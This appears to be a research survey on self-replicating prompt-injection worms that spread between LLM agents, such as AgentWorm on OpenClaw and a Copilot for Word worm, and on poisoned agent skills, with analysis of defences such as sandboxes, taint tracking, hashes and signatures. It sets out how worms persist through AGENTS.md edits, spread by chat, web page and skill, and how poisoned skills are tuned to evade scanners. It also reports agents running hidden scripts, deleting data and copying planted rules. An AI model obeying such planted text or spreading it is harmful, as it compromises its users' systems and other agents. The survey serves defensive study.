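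G(w ∥ x ∥ y) → payload ∥ x

The model, G, receives an input in which the attacker's text, x, sits between other pieces of text, w and y. Its output contains x again, along with the harmful content the attacker wanted, so another model that reads this output receives the same attack.

The researchers built an email assistant that stored all its user's messages in a database. To draft a reply, it retrieved the stored emails most relevant to the new message. An attack email could sit in the database until somebody else wrote to the user. If the assistant then retrieved the attack email, the model copied the attack into its reply, along with contact details from the user's other emails. The recipient's assistant stored the reply and could then spread the attack in the same way.

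Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on 50 real emails from one author's account. The worm's success depended on how many emails the assistant retrieved. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini always copied the attack, but the assistant retrieved the attack email only 5–10% of the time. With 35 to 50, the assistant usually retrieved the attack email, but Gemini copied the attack in at most 30% of cases. The worm spread best between these two ranges, about once in every two to five emails. A later version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) reports one newly infected assistant for every five emails written, and adds a filter that looks for the worm by checking how similar a model's output is to its input.

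Morris II never gained lasting control of the agent. Its text stayed in the email database and had no effect unless the assistant retrieved it. The assistant's standing instructions didn't change, and it could only write emails for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues call earlier attacks of this type single-hop and stateless. That is a little unfair to Morris II, whose text stayed in storage and could travel on to a third person, but they are right that it did not control the agent.

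They also describe AgentWorm as the first self-replicating worm to attack an agent framework in large-scale use. Brodt and colleagues list an earlier demonstration, AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories, so whether AgentWorm was first depends on what counts as such a framework.

### How AgentWorm takes over an agent

OpenClaw agents can take part in group chats with people and other agents. AgentWorm spreads when an infected agent approaches another one in such a chat. Each infection has three stages:

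- **Persistence:** the target adds the worm's text to its own AGENTS.md. One part goes among the startup steps and another among the rules for group chats.
- **Execution:** the next time the agent starts, it carries out the attacker's task. The researchers tried three tasks, which were collecting information about the computer, using up its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker's server.
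- **Propagation:** the added chat rule makes the agent pass the worm on when it replies or uses a tool where other agents can see it.

The startup step and the chat rule work independently, so an agent that refuses the attacker's task can still infect others. The researchers call such agents "asymptomatic carriers".

The worm can reach a new agent by three routes. The infected agent can share a link to a web page that holds the instructions. It can recommend a malicious skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, whose setup steps add the text to AGENTS.md. It can also send the text directly in the chat and then check that the target has copied it correctly.

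If the target doesn't comply right away, the infected agent writes a follow-up message with more reasons to do so. It has up to eight turns to succeed and can start again twice if it fails. A person wrote its instructions, but nobody guides it during these exchanges.

### What the trials found

The researchers ran an unmodified March 2026 version of OpenClaw in an isolated network. They tested every combination of five models, three routes and three tasks 50 times, for 2,250 trials. They counted a trial as a success only if all three stages worked. To check that the task had run, they restarted the agent and looked for a file that the task would have created.

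| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most successful route for every model except Minimax. Most attacks on GLM-5 through web pages and direct messages failed, but nine in ten through skills succeeded. However, the researchers say they set up parts of the test themselves, including pre-installed skill packages. The 82% figure for skills may therefore not measure whether the target would decide to install the skill, and it doesn't show whether a malicious skill would get past ClawHub's malware scan.

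The models also failed at different stages. Kimi and GLM-5 saved the worm about equally often, in 65% and 64% of trials. GLM-5 then nearly always carried out the task, while Kimi often refused the suspicious command after the restart, which reduced its execution rate to 48%. Kimi still passed the worm on in 55% of trials. Minimax and DeepSeek rarely refused, and most of their failures came from badly formatted output.

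Success appears to depend on the attacker's task, although the researchers conclude that it does not. In their trials, the success rate was 69% for collecting information and 57% for fetching further orders, a difference too large to be chance with 750 trials of each. When GLM-5 received the worm by direct message, the rates were 62% and 16%.

They also argue that repeated approaches wear down a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's infection rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after up to three. But if each attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 90% of the time. Repeated attempts helped the attacker, but these figures are no evidence that the model's resistance weakened.

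In all of a further 90 trials, the worm was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts, and the agent carried out the attacker's task after most of the restarts. This may not hold for other models. In Gadgil and colleagues' tests, Codex often deleted a planted rule about a private key.

### Why copied text loses its effect

The researchers tested how far the worm could spread by starting 90 chains and following each for up to five hops. Each hop infects one more agent. They don't name the model used in this test, but the paper's default is Minimax, the easiest of the five models to infect. The last column shows how often Minimax passed the worm on in the main trials.

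| Route | Average length of chain | Success per hop | Passed on in main trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% | 87% |
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% | 97% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% | 99% |

When the worm spreads through a web page or a skill, each infected agent sends the next one to the same file, so the text never changes. When it spreads through direct messages, each agent has to write the text out again, and small changes build up. In one example, a "Coordinator directive" turned into a "Peer suggestion", which gave later agents less reason to obey. The instructions for editing AGENTS.md also became vaguer, so those agents had less idea of what to do.

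The last two columns support this explanation. For web pages and skills, the success rate per hop was almost the same as in the main trials. Only direct messages did much worse in chains, where agents received copies of copies.

A worm that spreads through a fixed file needs that file to stay online. Taking down the page or skill would stop new infections by that route, though agents already infected would still have the text in AGENTS.md. A worm that spreads through direct messages has no central file that a defender could remove.

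Attackers can also design text that still works after it is summarized or paraphrased. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used language models to search for such wording. They report that this wording did better than ordinary attack text but give no figures for the comparison. Their worm spread for three hops, including between agents that were built on different frameworks and shared a chat. It infected GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 100% of tests, but both are older, smaller models, and the paper doesn't give the number of tests.

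### When an outbreak grows

A simple illustration shows why a worm can spread even if most chains break. Suppose each contact leads to infection 63% of the time, the overall rate in the AgentWorm trials. The chance of an unbroken chain of five infections is then only about 10%:

0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10

But an infected agent may contact more than one other agent. If each one reaches three new peers, it infects 1.9 of them on average:

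R = 3 × 0.63 ≈ 1.9

Epidemiologists call the average number of new infections caused by each case the reproduction number, R. An outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. In this example, the fifth round would produce about 24 new infections on average, because about a tenth of the 243 possible chains of five contacts would succeed at every step. About 7% of outbreaks would still end early by chance. If each agent reached only one new peer, R would be 0.63 and the worm would soon disappear.

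If the success rates per hop measured in the experiment stayed constant, a chain of five would remain unbroken about 82% of the time with skills, 47% with web pages and 22% with direct messages. These rates are well above 10%, probably mainly because 63% is an average across five models and the chains in the experiment seem to have used the most compliant one.

The 63% is also slightly too low for calculating spread, because it excludes carriers that passed the worm on without carrying out the attacker's task. Across the five models, agents passed it on in about 73% of trials, which would raise R in the example to 2.2.

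Zhang and colleagues made a larger projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number that the project reported as active in April 2026. They assumed that each infected agent meets k peers per cycle and infects each with probability p, while owners clean up a share γ of infected agents. In their model, the infected share of the population settles at:

I*/N = 1 − γ_c / β_c, with β_c = ln(1 + kp) and γ_c = −ln(1 − γ)

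With five peers per cycle and 5% of infected agents cleaned up, 95% to 97% of the population ends up infected, depending on the model. Even if owners clean up half of the infected agents each cycle, the share is 37% to 58%. But with that much cleaning and only one peer per cycle, the outbreak dies out at the average success rate.

The result therefore depends heavily on k, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. An assistant that talks only to its owner has no peers to infect, while one in a busy group chat may have dozens. The researchers also assumed that all agents have the same number of contacts.

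Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, uses hypothetical numbers to show how differences between agents can affect a worm's spread. In his example, two groups of agents each have too little contact among themselves to sustain an outbreak. When the groups also infect each other, the growth factor rises to 1.092, just enough for the worm to spread. Testing each group separately could therefore miss the risk. Isolating agents from outside contacts and limiting persistence reduces the growth factor to 0.381.

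### Defences against AgentWorm

The simplest defence is to add warnings to the agent's own instruction files. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of warnings, each stricter than the last, on four of the models, drawing the warnings from advice published by OpenClaw users. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%, and an explicit ban on changing workspace files at an outsider's request reduced it to 37%.

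Even the strictest warnings failed to stop half of the attacks through skills. Once the worm is in AGENTS.md, both the warning and the attacker's instructions are in files the model treats as trusted, and it often follows the more specific steps. The success rate of attacks through skills rose from 65% with the first set of warnings to 75% with the second. The researchers attribute this to how the model weighs the conflicting instructions, but with only 60 trials for each figure, the increase could easily be chance.

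OpenClaw's built-in controls did better. The researchers tested restrictions on the commands an agent can run, and a sandbox that confines its tools to a temporary environment.

| Defence | Saved the worm | Carried out the task | Passed the worm on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands blocked the attacker's tasks, but most infected agents could still spread the worm. OpenClaw has a separate tool for writing files, so an agent could still edit AGENTS.md without running a command. An owner who saw only that the harmful commands had failed might think the attack was over.

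The sandbox stopped the attack completely. It let the agent change only a temporary copy of AGENTS.md, which disappeared at the end of the session, so the defence didn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

An agent that can't write files may repeat the worm to others before the session ends. Zha and Wang found that their worm could still spread in one framework without file writes, although it no longer persisted. The AgentWorm researchers checked for spread in a new chat, so their test might not have detected spread within the original session.

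Few users seem to turn on the controls that help against such a worm. Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for public OpenClaw settings files and could analyse 82 of them. None had the sandbox on, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to reach the agent, but that doesn't help against a worm that arrives through a chat the agent already reads.

People who publish their settings may not be typical users, and many of the files were templates or backups. Only 14 came from active deployments. The survey found no sandbox among those 14, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 23%.

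Inconvenience may explain some of the neglect. The researchers found 14 complaints on GitHub about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One user had spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before choosing a less secure setting. The researchers recommend turning the sandbox on by default.

Zha and Wang propose a defence that tracks where text came from. They describe a worm's progress as a sequence:

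W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

The agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file f (W), later reads the file back into its context window (R), and then takes a risky action (A), such as messaging another agent. The symbol ≺ means "comes before". The defence labels the file as tainted and blocks the later read. It also blocks risky actions after the agent has read untrusted external material.

The researchers prove that no worm can complete the sequence if the harness checks every read and never loses a label. In their tests, the system blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They say it did not disrupt ordinary work, but they have not published measurements of its effect on everyday tasks. The claim seems optimistic for an assistant that reads and answers emails from strangers, since the rule against risky actions covers sending messages.

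### How realistic the experiment was

All the OpenClaw agents in the AgentWorm trials ran on one computer, and a simulated relay carried their messages. The software was real, but the conversations were much simpler than real ones. In an ordinary group chat, other messages could distract an agent from the worm's instructions, and a person might notice one agent asking another to edit its files. Zhang and colleagues accept that a real outbreak would spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop.

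The choice of models also limits the results. Four of the five ranked among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, so they reflect what a large group of users run. But none of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' email tests, OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted simple injections but often accepted optimised ones, so it is hard to guess how they would respond to AgentWorm.

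The attack also worked on Nous Research's Hermes Agent, but only after changes. Hermes scans new skills before installing them, and the scanner blocked the original attack every time. Hermes also loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it. The researchers adapted the skill to pass the scanner and wait for a suitable conversation. The adapted skill succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

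The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in the general design of such agents. The result supports this for agents that load similar files and accept skills from strangers, but it also shows that design choices can make an attack harder. They did not test whether an infected OpenClaw agent could infect a Hermes agent directly.

### Worms in real products and real networks

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated a self-copying prompt in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he hid instructions in a document. When Copilot used the document as a source for a new report, it halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the report. Anyone who later used that report as a source could infect another document, even if the original document no longer existed.

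Måløy told Microsoft about the problem on 6 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, according to *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026). An update in April blocked his original wording, but a new version got through. In July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5, and Måløy defeated that fix a day later. He published his findings 144 days after first reporting the problem, but left out the exact text of the attack.

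This worm worked in a widely used product, but it did not give an attacker lasting control of Copilot. The instructions stayed in the documents, and the worm could spread only as fast as people created new documents from infected ones. Copilot could speed this up by finding an infected file in the user's online storage on its own.

TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware also demonstrated worm-like spread, through services connected to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found self-replicating injections in simulated environments. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents copied the text into their emails and files, but that OpenAI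 saw no effects outside the simulations. Attackers may therefore be able to use an automated system to write a worm's text.

These cases all come from researchers' tests. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a more elaborate attack, in which a hidden instruction spreads widely, waits for a trigger and then causes destruction. He found experiments or real incidents involving the separate parts, but no documented case that combined them all. An outbreak could still have gone unreported, particularly since infected agents can keep doing their normal work.

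A worm can also use AI to spread without injecting prompts into any agents. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to find and exploit weaknesses in ordinary computers. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, and ran its model on infected machines with powerful enough graphics chips. Making agents resistant to prompt injection would not stop this kind of worm, because the worm attacks flaws in software and settings.

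The Miasma worm, whose toolkit can plant hooks for coding agents, is already circulating, and it doesn't have to persuade an agent to let it in either.

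## Poisoned skill packages and integrity checks

In the AgentWorm trials, attacks through skills succeeded more often than attacks through web pages or direct messages. The user chooses to install a skill, and the agent is meant to follow it, so a poisoned skill meets less resistance than a poisoned document. Software publishers have long used integrity checks to detect tampering. These checks can reveal that someone has changed a file, but they can't detect the many poisoned skills that were already malicious when published.

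### What a skill contains and how it gains trust

Anthropic introduced its skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), several dozen agent products now use it, including Codex and Cursor. A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also contain scripts, templates and further instruction files.

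At the start of a session, the agent loads only each skill's name and description into the model's context. If a request seems to match a skill, the agent reads the rest of its SKILL.md file and follows the instructions, which may include opening other files or running scripts. The model normally receives only a script's output, not its code. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which a skill for making GIF images ran a script that also downloaded ransomware. The script encrypted the user's files while the model received the output of a normal image conversion.

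A user who installs a skill has agreed, at most, to the actions the skill declares, but the skill can direct the agent to take any action open to the agent, including undeclared ones. The Agent Skills standard includes an optional field that lists the tools a skill may use, but it does not require the software running the agent to enforce the list. Claude Code applies this field when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, ignores it.

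The user's approval also does not expire. It is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its files, so an author can rewrite the instructions a month later and keep the permission. An attacker who takes over the author's account gets the same permission.

A skill that can write files can also add text to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness then loads that text even in sessions that never use the skill, and uninstalling the skill doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues call this memory file poisoning. Their taxonomy lists it among 19 attack scenarios in seven categories, and also covers fake names, stolen credentials and the infection of other agents. The seven incidents they analyse cover 11 of the scenarios. None of the incidents involves a skill spreading an attack from one agent to another, so AgentWorm is still the best evidence for that.

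### How many malicious skills there are

First-hand counts of malicious skills on ClawHub differ by a factor of six. The security company Koi published the highest share in *ClawHavoc* (2026), which an OpenClaw agent helped to research. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues report that Snyk, another security company, found a much lower share. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, found almost the same share as Snyk.

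| Count | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 confirmed | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 likely | 1.9% |

Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Snyk's team manually checked the skills its scanner had flagged, while Koi was tracking a campaign that uploaded many similar skills. Li and colleagues cite an even higher count from the security company Antiy, which attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 publisher accounts by 5 February, including 677 to a single account. That total is hard to reconcile with a marketplace of about 4,000 skills, so Antiy may have counted copies or versions separately.

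Snyk's scanner also found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%. In its original post, Snyk (2026) told readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. This would be true only if people picked skills at random. A flagged issue is also weaker evidence than a confirmed attack. Another figure that sometimes appears beside these counts, 7.1%, comes from Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) and refers to 283 skills that expose passwords or keys through careless design.

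Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, and suggest that curation and popularity help to filter out bad ones. But popularity later proved a poor guide to safety, as Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill on skills.sh that reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The attackers had manipulated its ranking, so some of those installations may be fake. The hosting sites removed the skill within 12 hours of being notified, but copies remained on other sites and on users' computers because marketplaces have no way to recall an installed skill.

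### How often agents follow poisoned skills

An OpenClaw skill can add text to the agent's context before the user types anything. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used such text to present harmful actions as good practice without directly ordering them, a technique they call guidance injection. One of their skills described a project's version history as disposable, and when the user later asked for more disk space, the agent deleted the history.

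The researchers built 26 malicious skills covering 13 kinds of attack. They tested each skill on six models with two everyday requests, for a total of 312 runs in the simulated home folder of a fictional developer. Attack success rates ranged from 16.0% to 64.2%, depending on the model. Neither figure matches a whole number of the 52 runs each model completed, so they are probably averages across categories.

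The rates also combine very different outcomes. Ten of the skills counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action, but eight needed only unsafe advice, and another eight only an advertisement or similar text in the reply. In a control test without a malicious skill, a DeepSeek model still scored 0.5 in the category for lasting changes to the system, so the skills may not have caused all the behaviour counted as success.

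Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJect*, automated the production of poisoned skills. They started with 100 ordinary skills from ClawHub and used three agents. One hid harmful code in a separate script and rewrote SKILL.md so that running the script looked like normal setup. Another used the skill for an ordinary task, and the third checked the log to see whether the script had run. If it hadn't, the first agent revised the wording. This worked well on most models in Claude Code:

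| Model | Skills tested | Hidden script ran |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 100 | 97.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 100 | 94.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 83.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 30 | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 28.7% |

No model carried out malicious commands that the researchers wrote directly into SKILL.md. But Sonnet 4.6 ran nearly half of the scripts, even though it had twice refused hackerbot-claw's replacement CLAUDE.md. This suggests that it refused earlier in large part because the attacker's requests were conspicuous.

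The figures apply only when the user has installed the skill and the agent has chosen it for the task. They measure only whether the script ran, and the damage would depend on the agent's permissions. But the agent that wrote the poisoned skills used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a very old model, so a stronger one might do better. Skills written for GLM-4.7 worked unchanged on Sonnet 4.6 in 35.8% of tests, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses.

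Telling the agent to inspect every script before running it reduced the attack success rate on GLM-4.7 from 97.3% to 48.3%. It helped most against data theft, where the rate fell from 98% to 10%. The rate for unauthorised changes to files was still 77%, perhaps because many legitimate setup scripts also change files.

### Skills that models invent

Many users ask an agent to recommend a skill, and the agent may name one that doesn't exist. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this with 15,000 prompts. They took 5,000 from developer forums and built 10,000 from the descriptions of popular skills. They tested four models on their own and eight agent configurations. They counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in any registry they checked or on GitHub.

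On average, 36.0% of the distinct names from the models and 36.9% of those from the agents were invented, for a total of 5,669 names. Most of the systems could search the web, but this helped little. A search for "file-system-operations" finds plenty of relevant pages even though no skill has that name.

These percentages don't measure how likely a user is to receive a fake recommendation, because the systems often recommended nothing. Claude Code gave no name for 90.9% of the prompts, and 34.6% of the distinct names it did give were invented.

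An attacker can register a skill name that a model has invented and wait for an agent to recommend it. These names are often predictable. When the researchers repeated prompts ten times, Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name 7.8 times on average. They then published a harmless skill under one such name, "classification-model-builder", and gave Claude Code the prompt that had produced it. Claude Code recommended the skill and, when told to install it, found and installed the researchers' version. Coding agents had behaved similarly in the experiment Schneier reported, where researchers registered unclaimed package names that appeared on websites.

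In tests on four open-weight models, giving the models a list of relevant real skills cut the share of invented skill names from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-protected system named the right skill only about one time in six. Once an attacker registers an invented name, a list drawn from the registry could include it. Yuan and colleagues recommend that registries reserve names that models often invent, so that attackers can't claim them.

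### What a stored hash can detect

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

To use a hash as an integrity check, the harness computes the fingerprint H(f) when the user approves a file f, and stores the result as h. Before it loads the current version, f′, it checks whether:

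H(f′) = h

An integrity check can catch an attack like the malicious library in NVIDIA's example, which wrote an AGENTS.md file during a build. If the project already had an AGENTS.md and the harness stored its hash before the build, the hash would no longer match after the library overwrote the file. The harness could then refuse to load the new version or show the user what changed. It doesn't have to judge whether the new text is malicious, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker.

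The harness has to run the check whenever text from a control file is about to enter the context window. In NVIDIA's account, Codex followed the planted file during the same task, so a check at the start of the session would have come too early. If a project has no AGENTS.md to begin with, the harness has no hash to compare, so it needs a complete list of approved control files and must reject any others. This would also have stopped the file in the Downloads folder. The list and the hashes must be stored somewhere the library can't write, or the attacker can update them.

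Suppose an attacker puts a harmful script in a skill, signs the skill and publishes it. When a user installs the skill, the harness stores its hash. Each time the agent uses the skill, the hash matches and the signature is valid, because nobody has changed the files since the attacker signed them. Both checks have worked correctly, but the agent still runs the harmful script.

### Signatures and pinned versions

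A publisher signs a skill by using a private key to compute a signature from the hash of the skill's files. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A stored hash matches only one version of the skill, so every update needs new approval. If the user trusts the public key instead, an update signed by whoever holds the private key can pass without new approval.

Li and colleagues point out that a signature proves who wrote a skill but not what the author intended. It may not prove much about the author either if the marketplace doesn't verify identities. At the time of the large campaign in early 2026, ClawHub required only an account more than a week old. Signatures also fail if an attacker steals the private key. Hackerbot-claw used credentials stolen from Trivy to publish a tampered extension under the project's name. If a signing key had been stored with those credentials,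 the attacker could have signed the extension too.

Pinning a version means installing one exact release instead of whatever is newest. This prevents a malicious update from arriving automatically, but delays security fixes. Pinning the skill is not enough if the skill fetches other things when it runs. In January 2026, researchers at SafeDep demonstrated this with a script that used an outside package without specifying a version. The package could be harmless, or not yet exist, when someone reviewed the skill. If an attacker later published a malicious version, the script would install it on its next run. A lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package a program needs, prevents this.

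Instructions can change after review in the same way. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment by the security company Air Security. Its researchers published a skill with no malicious content that told agents to consult a documentation page the researchers controlled. The maintainers of a community repository reviewed and accepted the skill, and the researchers advertised it on Instagram. They then put their attack on the documentation page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they ran on the skill passed it, and a hash of its files would have stayed the same.

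Air Security scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822, about 12%, relied on at least one outside source of instructions that could change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook that replaced its own instructions with a fresh copy from a server every few hours, so whoever ran the server could redirect every agent that used it. Skill developers can avoid this by putting the documentation inside the skill, where a hash covers it. A harness could also refuse updates that bypass the registry.

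| Attack | Stored hash | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| A build overwrites AGENTS.md | Detects it | Detects it if the project signs the file |
| An attacker changes an installed skill | Detects it | Detects it unless the attacker has the key |
| The skill was malicious when the user approved it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The skill fetches malicious instructions later | Misses it | Misses it |
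| An attacker registers an invented name | Has no earlier version to compare | Misses it unless the user expects a certain publisher |
| The agent saves an attacker's rule to memory | Flags it, like every legitimate update | Misses it if the agent signs its own updates |

### Review by people and by scanners

A hash or signature is evidence that a file is safe only if someone has reviewed its contents first. GitHub lets a project require approval from named people before anyone merges changes to chosen files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. At ambient-code, this would have prevented hackerbot-claw's version from becoming the project's real instruction file, even if the reviewing agent had approved it, but the workflow would still have loaded the proposed file. The file that assigns the required reviewers needs the same protection, since one of the injections at Datadog targeted such a file.

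Human reviewers can also miss malicious instructions. Li and colleagues mention a Pillar Security demonstration in which an instruction file contained text written in invisible characters, which a model could read but a reviewer couldn't see. Software can easily flag such characters. It is harder to help a reviewer notice one malicious sentence in a long, dull file like the one in Downloads, or foresee what a link will lead to next month.

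Marketplaces handle too many skills for people to review them all, so they rely on scanners. Jia and colleagues tested four scanners on the poisoned skills they had made for GLM-4.7. Each scanner detected between 53.1% and 65.0% of them, with an average of 61.5%. If the scanners' mistakes were independent, all four together would miss only about 2%. Independence seems unlikely, because the attack splits its harmful content between prose and a script, and scanners that examine these separately will tend to miss the same skills. Jia and colleagues also don't report a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many harmless skills the combined scanners would block.

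Liu and colleagues report that 94% of their malicious skills escaped detection. Detection looks slightly worse in their detailed results, where two scanners flagged one skill out of 26 and a third flagged none. The researchers used a language model as a mock security reviewer while writing the skills, and revised each skill until it passed. The result therefore shows what a careful attacker can achieve, but is weak evidence of how scanners perform on ordinary malware.

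They also submitted the skills to a commercial service that scores risk from 0 to 100. The ten most dangerous skills averaged under 20, while an official self-improvement skill scored 100. The researchers take the high score as a sign that the service can recognise obvious threats. It might equally mean that the service gives high scores to skills that change the system, as a self-improving skill has to.

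Snyk's own results look much better, but they don't show that its scanner catches every malicious skill. All 76 confirmed malicious skills triggered its detectors for malicious code and suspicious downloads. The team found these skills by checking what the scanner had flagged, so any it missed could not be among the 76.

### Files that are supposed to change

Li and colleagues recommend using hashes to monitor an agent's memory and configuration files. They argue that this would not restrict any legitimate skill, because none needs to change core memory files without the user knowing. Their argument fits AGENTS.md in a project where people write the instructions, but it fits poorly with agents that learn, such as Claude Code, which saves notes unprompted. Liu and colleagues found that the skill "self-improving-agent", which adjusts the agent's behaviour according to use, had 221,000 downloads.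 If the harness raised an alarm after every change, users of such an agent would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

For these files, the check has to establish whether a change was authorised. One way to write the condition for accepting a new version of file f is:

w ∈ W_f and S ⊆ T_f

Here w is the person or program that made the change, and W_f is the set of people and programs allowed to write to the file. S is the set of sources that influenced the new text, and T_f is the set of sources the user trusts for that file. The harness should accept the change only if the writer is allowed to write to the file and the user trusts every source for it.

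Checking what made each change would catch Cisco's malicious package, which overwrote MEMORY.md directly, and HiddenLayer's script, which changed HEARTBEAT.md. The harness could do this by making all legitimate changes itself and storing a new hash after each one. Any other change would then cause a hash mismatch. But on an ordinary computer, a malicious script may run with the same access as the harness, so the operating system would need to protect the hashes.

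The condition on sources matters when the agent writes the malicious rule itself. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code, an authorised writer, often saved rules that came from documents. To enforce the condition, the harness would have to record that the agent had read an outside document before saving the rule, much as Zha and Wang's defence tracks text from untrusted sources. A strict version would prevent an agent from saving anything after it had read an email from a stranger, but much of what a personal assistant learns comes from email.

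Tiered memory is a compromise. The user's rules go in a top tier that only the user can change. The agent can write its working notes to a middle tier, and anything based on outside material goes in a bottom tier, labelled with its source and an expiry date. The harness can enforce who writes to each tier, but the model still reads them all as text and may follow an instruction in the bottom one. The harness also has to stop the agent from moving text to a higher tier. GPT-5.2, for example, copied a planted rule into AGENTS.md.

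A user can also approve changes instead of whole files. The harness shows only the lines that have changed since the last approved version, so there is far less to read. To avoid constant requests, Li and colleagues suggest asking again only when a change's effect on the agent's behaviour passes some threshold. The threshold can't depend on length, because three lines of text were enough to redirect an agent in a study they cite. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how a change in wording will affect behaviour. A simpler rule would require approval for every change to the top tier and none for ordinary notes.

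Rollback deals with attacks that get through. If the harness keeps dated copies of the control files, the user can restore one from before the attack. This requires knowing when the attack happened, and it removes anything useful the agent has learned since the copy was made. It cannot recover a stolen key or undo changes outside the control files, such as the vulnerable package that agents installed in Gadgil and colleagues' experiment.

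Nobody seems to have published success rates for tiered memory or for rollback to a chosen date. The closest evidence on rollback is the sandbox in the AgentWorm trials, which kept the worm from persisting by discarding every change to AGENTS.md. But discarding every change also prevents the agent from learning anything through that file. The closest evidence on approval is Huang and colleagues' reminder to ask the user first. It worked well for PDFs but poorly for plain text, probably because the model had to decide when to ask. A harness that asked the user about every change to a protected file would not depend on that decision.

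### What products and registries check

ClawHub began scanning skills in February 2026 in response to the malicious campaigns, and OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published there. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub computes a SHA-256 hash of each skill and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database. If it finds none, it uploads the skill for VirusTotal's Code Insight tool to analyse. At the time, ClawHub automatically approved skills rated "benign" and showed a warning for those rated "suspicious".

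The hash here identifies files that VirusTotal has seen before, rather than checking a file's integrity. An attacker can avoid a match by changing one character, so detection then depends mostly on the analysis of new files.

ClawHub also has a language model review each skill. On 3 March, ClawHub (2026) published a verdict by GPT-5-mini that rated one skill "benign" with high confidence. The skill collects security reports on other skills, so a cautious user might install it. Koi found fake security scanners among the malicious skills, so a good description doesn't show that a skill is safe. OpenClaw's command-line tool, ClawScan, can run several scanners on the same skill and compare their results.

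Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, supply the scanners on skills.sh, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). Li and colleagues write that the major marketplaces have no mandatory security review, which seems out of date for ClawHub, where every published skill is now scanned. They are right that a scan establishes much less than the word "review" implies.

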